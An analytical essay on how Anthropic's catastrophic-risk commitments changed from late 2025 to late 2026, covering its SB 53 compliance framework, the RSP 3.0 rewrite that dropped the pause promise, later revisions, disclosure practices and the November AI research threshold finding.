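SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. Anthropic endorsed the bill. On 19 December 2025 it became the first major AI company to say how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic's framework, the FCF, covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control. It also describes how Anthropic protects model weights and responds to safety incidents.

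Watchtower objects that Anthropic did not use the RSP for this purpose. Gallagher calls the FCF "significantly thinner" and says it sets out tiers of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. On this account, the state can enforce only the vague promises in the FCF, because Anthropic kept its detailed ones in the RSP.

When Anthropic published the FCF, it explained that the RSP would remain a voluntary statement of what best practice should be, even where that went beyond the law or differed from it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) adds that the RSP and SB 53 use "catastrophic" differently. SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage. In the RSP, Anthropic uses the word for much larger harms, such as existential threats.

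These are fair reasons for having two documents, but they don't explain why the stronger promises had to stay in the voluntary one. Anthropic could have written the promise to pause into the FCF as well. The most likely explanation is legal exposure, since a company that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty. Anthropic dropped the promise from the RSP 67 days after publishing the FCF, so it may already have been reluctant to make the promise legally binding.

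"Thinner" is also only partly right. Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear risks and references to cyber operations from the RSP in version 3.0, but the FCF, as published in December, covered all three.

### What SB 53 requires when a framework changes

A large developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. The law does not define "material" or prohibit a company from weakening its framework.

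SB 53 is stricter than Anthropic's own rule for the RSP about giving reasons for changes. It is looser about timing, because it apparently lets a company change its framework first and tell the public up to 30 days later.

The duty probably does not apply to the RSP. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the full act, describes a single framework that covers ten listed topics, and Anthropic has designated the FCF as its framework. However, the act defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". The RSP arguably fits this definition, and a court could one day rule that it does.

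One other provision does apply to the RSP. It bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, wherever they make them, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Anthropic could therefore violate it by describing protections in the RSP that it did not have, but would not violate it by openly withdrawing a promise.

If Anthropic had made the RSP its legal framework, the promise to pause would have been enforceable until the company dropped it in February 2026. Anthropic could still have dropped it then, as long as it published the new text and a justification, and it did both anyway. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, according to Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2026). Gallagher put Anthropic's annual revenue at nearly $20 billion, which is more than $1 million every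 half hour.

When Anthropic published the FCF, it wrote that the law would keep companies' commitments from being "abandoned quietly". That is accurate for the FCF, but the law still lets companies abandon commitments if they do so openly.

### What version 3.0 removed

In version 3.0, effective 24 February 2026, Anthropic removed its original promise not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and sorted its safety measures into two groups. It will carry out the first group whatever its competitors do, and this group includes keeping protections at least as strong as ASL-3. The second group consists of recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. That group now includes security strong enough to stop states from stealing model weights.

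GovAI describes this as a change of baseline. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from a high level of protection and could lower it if competitors were careless. Under the new one, it starts from a lower level and raises it if competitors raise theirs or if Anthropic has a clear lead.

Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving models that could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research:

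- Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong case that it has contained the risk, and Anthropic's own safeguards are weaker.

Neither covers a close race against careless competitors, which is when a promise to pause would cost the most and perhaps matter the most.

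Version 3.0 also replaced the two thresholds for AI research with one, roughly equivalent to the old AI R&D-5. This ended Anthropic's promise to write a case about misaligned goals when a model reached AI R&D-4. Two weeks earlier, the company had conceded that it was getting hard to rule out that its models had reached that threshold.

In return, Anthropic took on new duties to publish regular Risk Reports, which also cover some models it uses only internally, and to maintain the Frontier Safety Roadmap. GovAI points out that Anthropic cut its future obligations without lowering any protection already in place.

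### The reasons Anthropic gave

Anthropic gave three reasons in its announcement. First, the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Second, the federal government had moved towards promoting competitiveness and away from safety rules. Third, a single company might be unable to meet the requirements for more capable models. For example, Anthropic cited a RAND report that found security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

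Anthropic considered defining the higher safety levels so that it could easily meet them, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. It preferred to rewrite the policy before reaching those levels.

The policy itself puts more weight on competition. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen". Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told TIME more bluntly that Anthropic could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

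Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave a different kind of reason. He said the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models had not crossed a threshold, because crossing one could force a ruinous slowdown. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under that pressure. His reason is the most persuasive of those given, because it would apply even to a company that fully intended to keep its word. It also gives outsiders grounds to re-examine the close calls Anthropic made under the old policy.

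### Was the old promise ever unconditional?

Karnofsky (2026) wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post published on the day of the release, that the RSP had always warned that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post disagreed, saying that Anthropic employees had told them the company would revise the policy as it learned more, which is very different from making the policy depend on what competitors did.

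The older wording partly supports the commenter. According to GovAI, the 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The broader exception for careless competitors dates from October 2024, and Karnofsky's description fits that exception much better.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. Strictly speaking, it had not, because the policy allowed amendments and Anthropic withdrew the promise before it came due. But people who relied on the promise needed it to hold at exactly this stage, when keeping it was starting to look burdensome.

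### The Midas Project and GovAI

Gallagher's article, published after 20 March 2026, treats version 3.0 as the most important of the project's recent cases because it exposes a failure that current laws cannot address. The article cites a 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient.

Gallagher's diagnosis is surprisingly close to Anthropic's. Gallagher writes that the policy failed because its requirements "applied to Anthropic alone". Anthropic responded by lowering its own commitments and recommending rules for everyone, whereas Gallagher wants someone other than the companies to write the rules, as an independent board does for American accounting standards. One model the article cites comes from Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder who answered the Midas Project in 2025. They proposed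 that governments set the outcomes and license private bodies to work out the methods.

GovAI's two reviewers started out rather negative and became more positive. They reasoned that Anthropic could either keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the exception, or drop it and say so. They preferred the third option, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. They also feared that Anthropic would now be more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would copy the retreat but not the new reports.

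They also thought Anthropic could have promised more while giving up little, such as minimum staffing for the goals in its Roadmap, or board approval before it released models above a certain level of ability. This is a strong objection, because competition may explain why Anthropic could not promise to stop, but not why it could not promise minimum staffing.

### Press coverage and the Pentagon

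When the White House commitments disappeared in 2025, reporters learned of it from a watchdog and had to guess at the reason. In 2026 they had the new policy, a long announcement and an interview with Kaplan. The coverage was hardly less critical. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* called the new reports "nice" but far short of the old commitment. But this time the argument was about whether Anthropic's reasons were good enough rather than whether it had hidden something.

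Some reporters still looked for an unstated motive. Firstpost noted that the revision came amid tensions between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense. The main evidence for a connection is the timing. Karnofsky wrote that he had pushed for the change for about a year, which suggests that the idea came well before the dispute, though pressure from the Pentagon could still have affected the release date. One of Anthropic's stated reasons was political, but it concerned the lack of federal safety rules.

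### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic revised the RSP four more times by July 2026. It published redlines for the first three revisions on its policy page, but none for version 3.0.

**Version 3.1** (2 April) clarified the threshold for AI research. The wording in version 3.0 could have meant either that AI doubled the pace of progress or that it doubled researchers' productivity, and Anthropic chose the first. This is probably the harder condition to meet, since doubling researchers' output does not necessarily double progress. Anthropic also said it could still pause whenever it wanted to. On its web page, it called these "two minor updates" that did not significantly change the substance. It was a little franker in the changelog, where it described "some substantive changes" to the threshold and listed a third item, on how it uses staff feedback on Risk Reports.

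**Version 3.2** (29 April) strengthened oversight by giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. Anthropic did not rate the significance of this change.

**Version 3.3** (26 May) revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern" and refined the rules for reporting on individual models between Risk Reports. Anthropic did not say whether the new threshold was easier or harder to cross.

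**Version 3.4** (8 July) narrowed the AI research threshold again. The threshold no longer counts as crossed if AI speeds up research but other factors slow it down by as much. Anthropic also stopped promising complete Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance. At least 200 employees now receive them, and the rest get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic cited the sensitivity of some information and its own growth. The change weakens an internal check, because Anthropic relies on employees who have seen the full report to object if the public version hides too much.

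Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists recent changes to the RSP. Anthropic also keeps an archive of old Roadmap goals. In October, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) recorded that the company had met a safeguard-testing goal nearly three months early, and kept the goal's original wording and target date.

Version 3.4 appears to be the latest. In mid-November, the newest entry on the policy page was still the August Risk Report. It is unconfirmed whether Watchtower has logged anything about Anthropic since Gallagher's article.

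### Results of the four tests

| Change | Notice | Announcement | Changelog | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FCF | Yes, 13 days before SB 53 took effect | Yes, in a post | Not applicable to a new document | Yes, briefly |
| 3.0 | Same day | Yes, in a long post | Only a link to the post, with no redline | Yes, at length |
| 3.1 | Unconfirmed | Yes, on the RSP page, as "minor" | Yes, with a redline | Yes |
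| 3.2 | Unconfirmed | Yes, on the RSP page | Yes, with a redline | No |
| 3.3 | Unconfirmed | Yes, on the RSP page | Yes, with a redline | Yes, in a few words |
| 3.4 | Unconfirmed | Yes, in the August Risk Report | Yes, in five items | Yes, for most items |

Anthropic explained version 3.0, its largest retreat, more fully than any other change. It deleted the White House commitments without comment, though that deletion probably changed nothing of substance. But version 3.0 has the weakest changelog entry of any revision. Anthropic's own rule called for a full record, and the entry only links to a post about why Anthropic rewrote the policy. The post never uses the word "pause", and it doesn't mention that Anthropic ended the AI R&D-4 requirement or removed nuclear and radiological risks from the policy.

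Anthropic also changed its rule on notice. Under version 3.4, it may publish a new version on the day that version takes effect, rather than before. No changelog entry records this, so Anthropic probably made the change in the February rewrite.

### The threshold Anthropic met in November

The lost promise soon mattered. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in an amendment to its stock market listing prospectus that it had met the AI research threshold, based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic disclosed this publicly, but not where readers of the RSP would look.

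Five days earlier, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR had judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by mid-July, although it agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

Under version 2.2, a model that crossed the closest equivalent, AI R&D-5, would have needed at least the ASL-4 Security Standard, and Anthropic would have had to hold the model back until that standard was ready. The comparison is rough, because the old threshold concerned what a particular model could do, whereas Anthropic based its November finding partly on forecasts. Under the current policy, crossing the threshold commits Anthropic to ambitious security research, closer monitoring of its own AI development and outside review of its Risk Reports, but does not require a pause.

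Anthropic paused anyway, at least in part. According to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November that the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up.
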